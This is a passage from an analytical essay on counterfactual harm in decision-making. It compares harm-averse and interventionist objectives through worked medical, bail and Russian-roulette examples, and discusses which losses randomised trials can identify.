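Finally, the proposition covers only two treatments and two outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud imagine patients with latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, a sixth of them die and the rest stay as they are. On strong antibiotics, half recover with some side effects and half develop a highly drug-resistant form of the disease, which is worse than latent tuberculosis but better than death. If the six possible outcomes are scored from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects), the average is 3.5 with or without treatment,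 so there is no interventionist harm. But at least a third of patients must end up worse off than they would have been untreated, because half get the resistant disease and only a sixth would have died without treatment. Trial data are therefore enough to establish counterfactual harm in this case. An interventionist could still find the problem by checking how many patients do at least as well as latent tuberculosis, since this share falls from five sixths to a half. But that requires looking at the whole range of outcomes, and the definition of interventionist harm compares only averages.

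### Harm that nobody can prove

Proposition 1 concerns only the minimum amount of harm, and the true amount may be much larger. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) combines the same trial with different records. Of every 100 patients in these records, 70 choose treatment, of whom 28 recover, and 30 decline it, of whom 14 recover. In the combined data, treatment raises recovery from 10% to 40% among those who choose it and from 47% to 70% among those who decline it. Neither analysis proves any harm, but treatment could still be harming up to 16% of patients.

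This matters to a harm-averse doctor, who treats patients only if the probability of harm is below 0.28/λ. With a λ of 1, the doctor should treat, because 0.16 is below 0.28. With a λ of 2, the threshold is 0.14 and the data don't settle the decision. An interventionist would treat. Sarvet and Stensrud write that the two camps will make equivalent decisions "in uncontroversial settings", but here the camps agree about what the data prove and may still disagree about whether to treat. Watson and Beckers rightly distinguish knowing how much harm a treatment does from knowing enough to decide. The decision may require only an upper limit on harm, which Proposition 1 doesn't address.

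Neither analysis proves harm for Treatments 1 and 2 either, although one of the treatments kills 10% of patients who would have lived. Richens and colleagues' impossibility theorem is about the harm that actions do, whether or not anyone can prove it, so Proposition 1 doesn't refute the theorem.

Recording patients' preferences might reveal which drug is harmful. If all robust patients declined treatment 2 and everyone else wanted it, the data would show that it lowers survival from 100% to 80% among those who decline it, which would prove a harm of 0.1. But if preferences reflected robustness only partly, some of the harm could still be attributed to either drug without changing any survival rate in either preference group.

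### What to say to someone who prefers treatment 1

Many people will still prefer treatment 1, even though both treatments have the same survival rate. An interventionist could accommodate them by letting the utility of an outcome depend on the treatment, which Sarvet and Stensrud's definition allows. A death on treatment 2 would then count as worse than a death on treatment 1. But this doesn't explain why the deaths should count differently. It is also still a factual objective, so it fails if the drugs exchange mechanisms.

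A better reply is that the story contains more information than the trial. It includes how common robustness and the allergy are and that the two are independent, which experiments could check. With a perfect test for robustness, a new trial would show that treatment 2 lowers the survival of robust patients from 100% to 80%, while treatment 1 leaves it at 100%. We can therefore prefer treatment 1 because it makes no group of patients worse off on average, without comparing two outcomes in the same patient. Robust patients are half of all patients, so their 20-point loss under treatment 2 is a loss of 0.1 overall, which equals the treatment's counterfactual harm.

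To give this reply, the interventionist has to widen the definition. Robustness is not a relevant feature for today's patient, because nobody has measured it, so prescribing treatment 2 does no interventionist harm as Sarvet and Stensrud define it. The definition would have to include features that doctors know about but can't yet measure in the patient. The interventionist would also have to be harm averse about groups, giving extra weight to a group's losses, because the other patients gain more from treatment 2 than robust patients lose. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern remark in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) that this debate has been only about harm to individuals, although health policy usually concerns groups. But an ordinary trial is no longer enough to apply the widened definition, because the doctor has to know something about the mechanism, as Richens and colleagues say a safe agent must.

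The same knowledge is a reason to study treatment 2 further. If a test could identify allergic patients, doctors could give them treatment 1 and everyone else treatment 2. All of the 80% without the allergy would survive, and so would 80% of the rest, for a total of 96%. Someone who prefers treatment 1 today might then want treatment 2 for most patients.

The hardest case for the interventionist is when no measurable feature separates the patients a drug kills from those it saves. The intuition about treatments 1 and 2 gives little support to the view that a drug is still worse in this case if it kills people who would have lived, because the story about those treatments explains who dies and why. Without such an explanation, it is much less clear that people would care whether those who died would otherwise have lived, or how anyone could have found out.

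Watson and Beckers also consider the assumption that, given all the causes of recovery, treatment never lowers any patient's chance of recovering. If every patient's outcome were settled in advance, this would mean that treatment harmed nobody. If outcomes are partly a matter of chance, the probability of counterfactual harm in their example could still be as high as 0.115, because some patients would recover by chance without treatment but not with it. That is low enough for a doctor with a λ of 2 to treat. Watson and Beckers suggest allowing for this when choosing λ, for example by looking at how much harm the calculation assigns to a treatment that has no effect on anyone's chances. An interventionist needs no such adjustment, because a treatment that lowers nobody's chances does no interventionist harm. The interventionist verdict seems better here, since no patient could complain that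 the doctor had made their prospects worse.

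## Which harm-averse objectives can be computed from experiments?

Trial data are enough to detect interventionist harm, but they usually don't determine the harm penalty of Richens and colleagues. Some objectives also depend on what would have happened under other actions, yet trial data still determine which action scores best. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* shows which objectives have this property and what kinds of harm aversion they can express.

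### Additive losses

The paper works with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, so a lower loss is better. A counterfactual loss ℓ(d; y) depends on the decision d and on y, the full list of a person's potential outcomes. It is additive if one can write it as

ℓ(d; y) = ϖ(y) + Σ ωₖ(d, yₖ),

where the sum runs over all the available actions k. Each weight ωₖ depends on the decision and on the outcome under action k alone. The intercept ϖ can combine the outcomes in any way, but it doesn't depend on the decision.

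The main theorem assumes ignorable treatment assignment, which means that among people with the same recorded features, the action a person gets is independent of their potential outcomes, and every action is possible for everyone. A randomised trial satisfies this by design. Under this assumption, the data determine the difference in expected loss between any two policies if and only if the loss is additive. They determine the expected loss itself if and only if the loss can be written without an intercept.

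Experiments are enough to compare policies under an additive loss because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Apart from the intercept, each term's average depends only on the outcome distribution under one action, which is a margin of the table. The intercept can depend on the table's interior, but it is the same for every policy and cancels when we compare two of them.

To see why nothing else works, take two actions and two outcomes, and let g(y₀, y₁) be the extra loss from treating a person whose outcome is y₀ if untreated and y₁ if treated. Varying φ, as in the proof of the impossibility theorem, changes the interior of the table and leaves the survival rates alone. It changes the expected extra loss by

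φ × [g(1, 1) + g(0, 0) − g(1, 0) − g(0, 1)].

If the bracket isn't zero, two populations with identical trial results differ in how much worse treating is than not treating, so the trial can't determine that quantity. If it is zero, g is the sum of a function of y₀ and a function of y₁, so the loss is additive. The paper's proof extends this to any finite number of actions and outcomes.

When survival is all that matters, the harm penalty for treating someone is λY(0)(1 − Y(1)). It equals λ for a patient who dies treated but would have lived untreated, and zero for everyone else. Its expansion contains Y(0)Y(1), the product of two potential outcomes, so the average penalty generally can't be computed from experiments.

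| Patient | Extra loss from treating |
|---|---|
| Lives either way | 0 |
| Dies either way | 0 |
| Lives only if treated | −1 |
| Lives only if untreated | 1 + λ |

The bracket equals 0 + 0 − (1 + λ) + 1 = −λ, which is zero only if the agent is indifferent to harm.

For example, suppose that in one town half the patients live either way and half die either way. In another, half live only if treated and the other half live only if untreated. Survival is 50% in both towns, with or without treatment, so a doctor couldn't use any trial to tell them apart. Yet a harm-averse doctor would assign no penalty to treating everyone in the first town, where treatment makes no difference, and an average penalty of λ/2 per patient in the second, where treatment kills half of them.

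The theorem concerns formulas that work in every population, so it allows for special cases in which some outcome is certain and the range of possible harm narrows to a single value.

### Comparing policies without scoring them

For some losses, such as regret, a trial can determine the difference in average loss between two decisions but not the average loss of either one. A person's regret is the best outcome they could have had minus the outcome they got. The best outcome depends on all the potential outcomes together, so a trial can't determine its average. But it is the same whatever the doctor decides, so it cancels when two decisions are compared.

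| | Expected regret if treated | Expected regret if untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With only two options, the regret from treating is counterfactual harm, and the regret from not treating is the benefit patients miss. A trial shows that treating everyone leads to 0.3 less regret than treating nobody, but it can't show how much regret treating everyone still causes. A hospital could therefore choose the policy with the least regret and be unable to report the amount.

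Ang Li and Judea Pearl had found part of this result in 2019. Their condition, gain equality, says that for each decision, the losses for someone who lives either way and someone who dies either way must add up to the same total as the losses for someone who lives only if treated and someone who lives only if untreated. They showed that a trial then determines the expected loss. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* proves that the condition is also necessary, and that choosing between two actions requires only the weaker condition that the bracket above is zero. Regret violates gain equality and meets the weaker condition. (Sarvet and Stensrud use the name "gain equality" for the weaker condition.)

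With two actions and two outcomes, a counterfactual loss consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of decision and response type. An ordinary loss, which depends only on the decision and the outcome that occurs, leaves four of them free. Gain equality leaves six free. Additivity leaves seven free, so it imposes only one equation, but any positive λ violates that equation.

### Two options

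One can get an additive loss from the harm penalty by dropping either of its factors:

- λY(0) charges the doctor for treating anyone who would have lived untreated, including patients who live either way.
- λ(1 − Y(1)) charges the doctor for every death on the treatment, including patients who would have died anyway.

The charge for deaths on the treatment is part of an ordinary loss, because it depends only on what happens. The charge for treating people who would have lived depends on Y(0), which nobody sees in a treated patient, but we can remove it by subtracting λY(0) from the loss of both options, which doesn't change which is better. The result is an ordinary loss in which an untreated patient who lives counts as 1 + λ lives instead of one. The doctor then treats only if the probability of survival with treatment is more than 1 + λ times the probability without it.

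The same conversion works for every additive loss with two options, even with more than two outcomes. If the doctor's loss includes a penalty for an unseen outcome under the other option, one can instead subtract that penalty from the loss for choosing that other option when the outcome occurs. With two options, then, any harm aversion that a trial can identify amounts to re-weighting the outcomes or adding a penalty for the action.

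The conversion also shows that we can learn little about people's motives from their choices, because each ordinary loss has infinitely many additive losses that rank policies in the same way. For example, when choosing between two treatments, a doctor who wants as many patients as possible to live will always make the same choices as one who wants as little regret as possible.

### Three options: release, supervise or detain

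With three or more options, an additive loss can do something that no ordinary loss can. In the paper's example, a judge must choose whether to release an arrestee before trial, release them under supervision such as electronic monitoring, or detain them. The good outcome is that the arrestee commits no new crime before trial, and the example assumes that detention guarantees this.

| Share of arrestees | If released | If supervised |
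|---|---|---|
| 20% | No crime | No crime |
| 25% | Crime | No crime |
| 20% | No crime | Crime |
| 35% | Crime | Crime |

A trial would show only that 40% commit no crime if released and 45% commit none if supervised. Suppose the loss is 1 for a crime, 0.03 for supervision and 0.3 for detention. The expected loss is then 0.60 for release, 0.58 for supervision and 0.30 for detention, so a judge who considers only these losses detains everyone.

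The judge may also care about restricting people needlessly. The additive loss in the example therefore adds a charge of r for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released, another r for detaining someone who would have committed none if supervised, and r/10 for supervising someone who would have committed none if released. The expected losses become:

- 0.60 for release
- 0.58 + 0.04r for supervision
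- 0.30 + 0.85r for detention

The judge detains everyone if r is below about 0.35, supervises everyone if r is between 0.35 and 0.5, and releases everyone if r is higher. An ordinary loss could reproduce any one of these choices by penalizing detention more heavily, but it couldn't reproduce how the choice varies between populations. Suppose that r is 0.4 and that a second county differs from the first only in what happens to people who are free without supervision.

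| | First county | Second county |
|---|---|---|
| No crime if released | 40% | 20% |
| No crime if supervised | 45% | 45% |
| No crime if detained | 100% | 100% |
| Expected loss of release | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Expected loss of supervision | 0.596 | 0.588 |
| Expected loss of detention | 0.640 | 0.560 |

The judge supervises people in the first county and detains them in the second. An ordinary loss scores each option by its results, which are the same in both counties, so it must rank supervision against detention the same way in each. The additive loss can reverse the ranking because fewer of the second county's detainees would have stayed out of trouble if released, so detention is less often needless there. These comparisons require only the crime rates under each option, which an experiment can measure.

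An additive loss reduces to an ordinary one if and only if the penalty for an unseen outcome doesn't depend on which other action the agent took, apart from a fixed amount per action. The bail loss doesn't meet this condition, because its penalty for needlessly detaining someone is ten times its penalty for needlessly supervising them. With two options there is only one other action, so the condition always holds.

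### What the additive bail loss leaves out

The judge can count needless restrictions because detention restricts everyone who is detained. The only uncertainty is how the person would have behaved under a milder option, and the loss considers one milder option at a time. Suppose the loss also includes harm to the public, adding a penalty p whenever someone commits a crime after release but wouldn't have under supervision, or commits one under supervision but wouldn't have after release. Each of these penalties depends on a product of two potential outcomes, so the trial no longer determines which option the judge should choose.

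If r is 0.5 and p is 1, the expected loss is 0.85 for release, 0.80 for supervision and 0.725 for detention, so the judge should detain. But the same crime rates would result if nobody committed a crime only under supervision and 5% committed one only after release. The losses would then be 0.65, 0.60 and 0.725, so the judge should supervise.

Even the penalty for needless detention is slightly odd, because it adds 2r to the judge's loss when a detainee would have stayed out of trouble under both milder options. Many judges would presumably prefer to add r once if any milder option would have worked. In the example, at least one milder option would have worked for 65% of arrestees, but the trial is compatible with anything from 45% to 85%, so this more natural penalty isn't additive. A judge who wants a loss that a trial can identify has to accept the double penalty.

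Assumptions about how the actions work can help. One is monotonicity, which for several actions means that they can be ordered so that a stronger action never makes anyone's outcome worse. If there are also only two outcomes, every counterfactual loss has an additive form. For bail, monotonicity would mean that nobody commits a crime only under supervision, so release would cause exactly the 5% of extra crimes that the trial shows. For a treatment compared with no treatment, monotonicity would make the harm penalty zero.

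The paper also turns the test for additivity into a set of linear equations. The designers of an AI system could use this test to check a proposed objective before collecting any data, although the calculation grows exponentially with the number of actions. If the objective failed, they would need further assumptions or a rule for deciding without them.

### Penalising the upper bound

In an appendix, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on harm in the penalty when the causal model is unknown. When the only outcomes are survival and death, this bound is the smaller of the survival rate without treatment and the death rate with it. These rates are the averages of the two factors in the harm penalty, Y(0) and 1 − Y(1), and each overstates harm.

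The bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so each scores 0.8 − 0.2λ, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. An agent with λ = 2 would therefore refuse treatment 1, even though it harms nobody, and 30 more patients in every hundred would die.

Richens and colleagues write that the bound guarantees the desired degree of harm aversion. It does when the agent compares a treatment with the default, but not when it chooses between treatments. If a treatment scores higher than the default with the bound in the penalty, its expected benefit is at least 1 + λ times its expected harm. But suppose treatment 1 saved only 79% of patients and still harmed none. Its bound would be 0.21, so the agent would choose treatment 2 at every λ, even though treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would have lived.

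This happens in general when there are two outcomes. A treatment with higher survival never has a higher bound, so the penalty never favors a treatment with lower survival. Among treatments, the agent chooses the one with the highest survival rate, as an agent that ignores harm would. The penalty affects only whether it treats at all. If the agent can separate patients into groups, it may choose different treatments for different groups, but the same limitation applies within each group.

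(The appendix also gives a bound on the harm to a patient who has died on the treatment, but the printed ratio is upside down. For treatment 2 it gives 0.4, although the harm is 0.5. The correct bound is 1.)

### Minimising the worst-case shortfall

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) compares the agent's policy with another policy under every joint distribution that fits the data. The agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to the comparison policy. The paper considers three comparison policies: never treating, always treating, and the best policy for someone who knew how much harm the treatment does. The last of these gives the rule that statisticians call minimax regret.

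For either treatment 1 or treatment 2, the gain from treating is 0.3 − λ × harm, where harm ranges from 0 to 0.2. Compared with the best policy, treating falls short by up to 0.2λ − 0.3, when harm is 0.2, and not treating falls short by up to 0.3, when harm is 0. The agent should treat if λ is below 3, because 0.2λ − 0.3 is then less than 0.3. Similar calculations give the other two rows.

| Comparison policy | Amount of harm the rule in effect assumes | When the agent treats |
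|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0.2 | λ below 1.5 |
| Best policy if harm were known | 0.1 | λ below 3 |
| Always treat | 0 | Any λ |

Comparing with "never treat" leads to the same decisions as penalising the upper bound. Minimax regret in effect sets harm halfway between its bounds, which happens to be correct for treatment 2 and wrong for treatment 1. None of these rules distinguishes the two treatments. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that all three reduce to a problem that involves only the outcome distributions under each action, so although the method starts from response types, it amounts to another way of weighing survival rates.

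They also applied the method to right heart catheterization, an invasive procedure for diagnosing heart problems. The resulting treatment rules depended substantially on the comparison policy and on the relative weights given to harming patients and failing to save them. Limiting the share of patients that a rule might harm increased the share it might fail to save.

### Counting the ways a trial could have turned out

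Bounds treat all tables within the range alike. In *Starting Small*, Christy and Kowalski (2024) look for evidence that some are more likely than others. They treat a trial's participants as a fixed group with fixed response types, so only the assignment of treatment is random. For any proposed mix of response types, one can then count the possible assignments that would have produced the observed results.

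Suppose a trial treats one of its two participants, chosen at random, and both live. If both would have lived either way, this result was certain. If the untreated person would have died on the treatment, swapping the two would have led to a death, so this result had only a 50% chance. The likelihood therefore favours the explanation in which the treatment harms neither person.

Christy and Kowalski apply the method to a trial of high-dose vitamin C in 28 patients with sepsis. Two of the 14 treated patients died, compared with nine of the 14 untreated. The best-fitting explanation is that the treatment would save 21 of the 28 and kill the other seven, in which case these results would occur about 15% of the time. But they would occur about 13% of the time if the treatment would save 14 patients and kill none, with ten living either way and four dying either way. (The paper swaps the last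 two figures, but if only four patients would live either way, five could not have survived untreated.) If every mix of response types is assumed to be equally likely before seeing the results, the treatment would kill an expected 2.5 of the 28 patients.

Estimates of seven, 2.5 and zero from the same 28 patients show how little the likelihood adds. Christy and Kowalski (2024) are right that such evidence exists, but they acknowledge in *Counting Defiers* that it is weak. It also concerns only the people in the trial, so applying it to future patients requires a further step.

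The method works badly for treatment 2. In one possible trial of 20 patients, eight of the ten treated patients live and five of the ten untreated do. The explanations that match these survival rates exactly differ in how many of the 20 patients would be killed by treatment but live without it. If that number is zero or four, this result has a 16.4% chance. If it is two, which is the true rate for treatment 2, the chance is 14.0%, the lowest for any of these explanations. The figures would be the same for treatment 1, since the survival rates are the same.

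Christy and Kowalski consider an agent that counts harm twice as heavily as benefit. They report that in samples of up to 50 people, their likelihood rule often has a better worst case than a rule based on the bounds. They also note that ignoring the data and tossing a coin would beat every rule they tested by that criterion. The comparison is therefore a poor reason to choose the likelihood rule.

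### Choosing among the rules

Sarvet and Stensrud object that these methods generally lead to different decisions even as the sample grows, so choosing one is "one additional subjective researcher degree of freedom". An agent with a λ of 2 withholds treatments 1 and 2 if it compares with "never treat", but gives them if it uses minimax regret. Neither a larger trial nor following the patients afterwards would resolve the disagreement.

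λ is subjective too, but it expresses how much someone minds causing harm, and people can reasonably differ about that. The rules also set the amount of harm, without any evidence about the drug. An agent's designers could instead state the amount of harm they are assuming and defend it with what they know about how the drug works. Their knowledge of robustness and the allergy would support a figure of zero for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

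## Is it coherent and defensible to accept worse outcomes in order to do less harm?

Even a doctor who knew exactly how much harm each treatment does would have to decide how many lives to give up to do less harm. For example, a third treatment might save 82% of patients, compared with 80% for treatment 1, but kill 10% who would have lived untreated.

| Of every 1,000 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 3 |
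|---|---|---|
| Live with or without treatment | 500 | 400 |
| Live only if treated | 300 | 420 |
| Live only if untreated | 0 | 100 |
| Die either way | 200 | 80 |
| Survivors if everyone is treated | 800 | 820 |

With λ at 1, treatment 1 scores 0.80 and treatment 3 scores 0.72. The harm-averse doctor therefore chooses treatment 1, and 20 more patients in every 1,000 die than with treatment 3. Any λ above 0.2 leads to the same choice. With λ at 1, treatment 3 would only tie with treatment 1 even if it also saved the 80 patients who die under either treatment.

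### More people die

Giving each patient the treatment with the best chance of recovery, given what the doctor knows, produces the most recoveries, so a rule that leads to different decisions must produce fewer. Dawid and Senn call this their "simplest, but most incisive" criticism, and they find it hard to see how such a rule could be ethical. In their example, which uses Mueller and Pearl's drug, a doctor with a λ of 2 who doesn't know men's preferences withholds the drug from all of them, and 28 fewer men in every 100 recover.

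Sarvet and Stensrud get the same result from a reformulation by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which a harm-averse policy-maker minimises deaths subject to limits on the share of patients harmed and the share left unsaved. Adding these limits can't lower the minimum number of deaths, so in general "more people will die".

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to any objective that includes something besides survival. A health service that refuses to pay for an expensive drug also accepts more deaths, and few people think that this alone makes the refusal unethical. They ask what the service gets in return. Money saved on one drug can pay for another, and patients notice if they have fewer side effects. It is harder to say who gains when a doctor avoids counterfactual harm. It may be the 100 patients whom treatment 3 would kill, but treatment 3 would also save 120 extra patients, and nobody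 can tell who belongs to either group. As far as anyone knows, each patient has an 82% chance of living on treatment 3 and an 80% chance on treatment 1, so a patient who simply wants to live should ask for treatment 3.

Some patients may also care about what would have happened otherwise. Sarvet and Stensrud accept that patients are free to do so, but object to policy-makers deciding this for everybody, because the policy then "coerces conformity to an unverifiable metaphysics", whereas anyone can count the deaths under an ordinary policy.

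The doctor who chooses treatment 1 also accepts more deaths for a reduction in harm that may not exist. A large trial would confirm the 20 extra deaths, but it would show only that the harm of treatment 1 is between 0 and 0.2 and the harm of treatment 3 is between 0 and 0.18. If the doctor is wrong about how the drugs work, and treatment 1 is the one that kills people who would have lived, then choosing it leads to both 20 more deaths and more harm.

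Treatments 1 and 2 have equal survival rates, so the objection that harm aversion leads to extra deaths doesn't apply to them. But the choice between them then depends entirely on the part of the table that no trial has tested.

### Two games of Russian roulette

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) describe a choice in which giving up lives to avoid harm looks absurd. You have to play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber gun, and someone offers to swap it for a seven-chamber gun that also has one bullet. Swapping lowers your risk of death from one in six to one in seven.

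Suppose the outcomes with the two guns are independent. The swap "saves" you if you would die with the old gun but live with the new one, which has probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. It "kills" you if you would live with the old gun but die with the new one, which has probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If killing counts twice as much as saving, the swap is worth 6/42 − 2 × 5/42 = −4/42, and you should keep the more dangerous gun.

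This verdict depends on the two guns' outcomes being independent. Suppose instead that a machine draws one random number between 0 and 1. The six-chamber gun would fire if the number is below 1/6, and the seven-chamber gun would fire if it is below 1/7. The outcomes are then aligned, because anyone who would die with the seven-chamber gun would also die with the six-chamber gun.

| Of 42 players | Independent | Aligned |
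|---|---|---|
| Live with either gun | 30 | 35 |
| Live only with the seven-chamber gun | 6 | 1 |
| Live only with the six-chamber gun | 5 | 0 |
| Die with either gun | 1 | 6 |
| Deaths with the six-chamber gun | 7 | 7 |
| Deaths with the seven-chamber gun | 6 | 6 |

When the outcomes are aligned, the swap saves one player in 42 and kills nobody, so even the most harm-averse player should swap. Because the death rates are the same in both columns, no number of games would show which column is right.

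If the outcomes are independent, the double weight has even stranger results. A player with the six-chamber gun should refuse any replacement with fewer than 11 chambers. A player who starts with the seven-chamber gun should keep it, so the preference between the two guns depends on which one the player starts with. A player should also refuse to move from six chambers to seven, from seven to eight, and so on up to 12, but should accept a single move from six to 12.

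Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the guns with a snakebite. To keep the same odds, suppose that one bite in six delivers a lethal dose of venom, and that an antivenom works against any dose but kills one person in seven through an allergy. If the allergy is independent of the dose, the "independent" column now describes real groups of people. Five in every 42 have the allergy but no lethal dose, so the antivenom would kill them when the bite would not have. Whether a patient has the allergy and whether the dose is lethal are both already fixed before treatment, and a test might reveal them. It is easier to sympathise with a doctor who hesitates here, even though the antivenom lowers the death rate by exactly as much as the safer gun. With the guns, no fact about a player determines whether they would die, because nobody has spun the cylinder yet.

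### Random potential outcomes

Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that anyone who wants to give killing extra weight should let potential outcomes be random. On their proposal, a player has a 5/6 chance of living with one gun and a 6/7 chance with the other, rather than a fixed outcome with each. The extra weight applies if an action lowers the player's chance of living. Switching from the first gun to the second raises that chance, so switching does no harm, and the player should switch. In this example, the proposal is equivalent to interventionist harm.

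Koch and Imai, writing with the economist Tomasz Strzalecki, reply that randomness isn't what changes the verdict, since random and fixed potential outcomes can produce exactly the same table. The verdict changes because Gelman and Mikhaeil put survival rates into a formula designed for outcomes, and there is more than one way to do that. Let y₀ be the outcome with the six-chamber gun and y₁ the outcome with the seven-chamber gun, and let saving a life count half as much as taking one. One can then write the advantage of swapping in either of these ways:

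- ½ × (1 if y₁ > y₀, otherwise 0) − (1 if y₀ > y₁, otherwise 0)
- ½ × y₁(1 − y₀) − y₀(1 − y₁)

The two formulas agree when every outcome is 0 or 1. With outcomes of 5/6 and 6/7, the formula with comparisons gives ½, so the player should swap, but the formula with products gives −1/21, so the player should not. Using products amounts to assuming independence, as Beckers does when outcomes are truly chancy. Infinitely many other formulas would also match these two when every outcome is 0 or 1.

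Koch and Imai add that, under mild conditions, when an agent uses Gelman and Mikhaeil's proposal to choose between two options, it could always make the same choice without counterfactuals. In the roulette case, the player just picks the gun with the higher survival rate. The proposal therefore removes the asymmetry it was supposed to make workable. This is a problem for someone who wants the asymmetry, but Gelman writes in a short response to Koch and Imai that he doesn't see the appeal of utilities based on counterfactuals.

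The proposal also doesn't specify which facts to hold fixed when calculating the chances. If we ignore the venom and the allergy, the antivenom raises everyone's chance of living from 5/6 to 6/7 and harms nobody. If we take both into account, every patient's chance is 0 or 1, and the antivenom kills five in 42. To treat the snakebite differently from the guns, we would have to include everything that is already settled about the patient, and we can't learn from a trial whether we have done so.

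### The same numbers in a hospital

Koch and Imai think the verdict on the guns looks absurd only because nobody has harm-averse preferences about Russian roulette. They apply the same numbers to a doctor choosing between standard care, with an 83% survival rate, and an experimental drug, with an 86% survival rate. If the outcomes are independent, the drug saves 14% of patients and kills 12% who would have lived on standard care. They find it reasonable for a doctor to stay with standard care, out of respect for "do no harm" or from fear of a malpractice suit.

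A similar case could arise with bail. Suppose that five in six arrestees commit no crime if a judge releases them, and that six in seven commit none if they join a supervision programme. If the two outcomes are independent, 12% of arrestees would commit a crime only because of the programme. A judge might feel more responsible for those crimes than for the slightly larger number that the programme would prevent.

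The hospital example makes the preference easier to understand but the assumption of independence less plausible. Two guns with separate cylinders are independent, but the outcomes of two treatments for the same patient probably aren't, because the patient's general health affects both, as statisticians cited by Sawant and Stensrud point out. The drug would then kill fewer than 12% of patients. A doctor who gives killing double weight should refuse the drug only if it kills more than one patient in 42, or 2.4%, and the survival rates don't show whether it does. Fear of a lawsuit is a different kind of reason, since it concerns the doctor's interests.

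### What the axioms establish

According to Koch and Imai, Gelman and Mikhaeil also object that counterfactual utilities violate the axioms of classical decision theory. An agent that violates them may be open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the agent poorer and back where it started. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the theory in the 1940s. In its modern form it has four axioms about preferences between gambles:

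- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture is worse.

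An agent satisfies all four if and only if it maximises the expected value of some utility.

Koch and Imai reply that the theorem doesn't specify how to describe the results of a gamble. If the only possible results are living and dying, a player who prefers life but keeps the six-chamber gun violates the axioms, because the other gun gives a higher chance of living. But we can also describe a result as the action plus all the potential outcomes, for example "swapped guns and died, but would have lived with the old one". With results described this way, the player maximises an expected utility and satisfies all four axioms.

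By this test, random potential outcomes do worse than fixed ones. Suppose everyone in one town lives only if treated, and everyone in another lives only if untreated. A doctor who treats everybody would rather do so in the first town. If the towns merge, with 40% of the patients coming from the first, treating everybody lowers survival from 60% to 40%. On Gelman and Mikhaeil's proposal, treating everybody in the merged population is therefore exactly as bad as treating everybody in the second town, but the independence axiom implies that it should be better.

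Koch and Imai also identify the axiom that separates the two camps, which they call the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. An agent that accepts it is indifferent between two populations if it takes the same action in both, the patients have the same recorded features, and the results have the same distribution, regardless of what would have happened under another action. Dawid and Senn's rule satisfies this axiom. A harm-averse agent violates it, because it also cares how many of the patients who died would have lived under another action. A weaker axiom treats as irrelevant only which outcomes under different actions occur together in the same person, and it leads to the additive losses that experiments can identify.

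This answers the charge of incoherence, but coherence is a weak requirement. A player who wanted to die would also satisfy the axioms and keep the six-chamber gun. Describing results in more detail can also make many odd patterns of choice coherent. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so no utility that depends only on the money received fits both choices. Koch and Imai fit both with a utility that includes regret about what the other option would have paid. Such utilities are useful for describing people. Gelman accepts on his blog that they can make sense psychologically, but not as a standard for institutions' decisions.

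An interventionist satisfies the same axioms, so coherence doesn't require harm aversion either. Sarvet and Stensrud think a rational decision-maker might well use the interventionist approach. They report that Mueller and Pearl "strongly object" to this view, but the axioms don't support the objection.

Koch and Imai conclude that statisticians should find the best decision for a given utility and measure the uncertainty, but shouldn't tell decision-makers what to value. This division of labour is sensible when data can reduce the uncertainty. With the harm penalty, however, the best decision may depend on a number that no experiment will supply, which is a reason for a hospital to choose a different utility.

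### Going round in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud argue that minimising counterfactual harm can violate transitivity. They add a third option, weak antibiotics, to their example of latent tuberculosis. Outcomes in the example range from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest | 3.5 |
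| Weak antibiotics | 6 for a sixth of patients, 3 for the rest | 3.5 |

Suppose doctors replace the current standard of care whenever the new option would benefit at least as many patients as it would harm. Strong antibiotics benefit between a half and two thirds of patients compared with no treatment, so doctors adopt them. Weak antibiotics benefit between a half and two thirds compared with strong ones, so doctors switch again. But between two thirds and five sixths of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the rule leads doctors back to no treatment, where they started, whatever the joint distribution of potential outcomes.

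Interventionist harm can't lead to circular preferences, because each option has one expected utility. But the ranking depends on how one scores the outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud give one set of scores that puts strong antibiotics first and another that puts them last.

They acknowledge that their rule ignores the size of each harm, so moving from a cure with side effects to one without them counts as much as escaping death. They also consider giving harm more weight than benefit. Doctors who count each harm more than twice as heavily as each benefit never adopt either antibiotic, so their choices don't form a cycle.

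The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues also avoids the circle. If the default is always to give no treatment, each option has a single score. Strong antibiotics have an expected harm between 0.67 and 1, and weak ones between 0.67 and 0.83. The averages are equal, so giving no treatment ranks first for any positive λ. If the default is instead the current standard treatment, doctors switch only when the expected benefit is at least 1 + λ times the expected harm. Every switch that does any harm then raises expected utility, and none lowers it, so a series of such switches can't lead back to the start. But doctors may refuse every switch, like the player who refuses each extra chamber. In the tuberculosis example, they would keep whichever option they started with.

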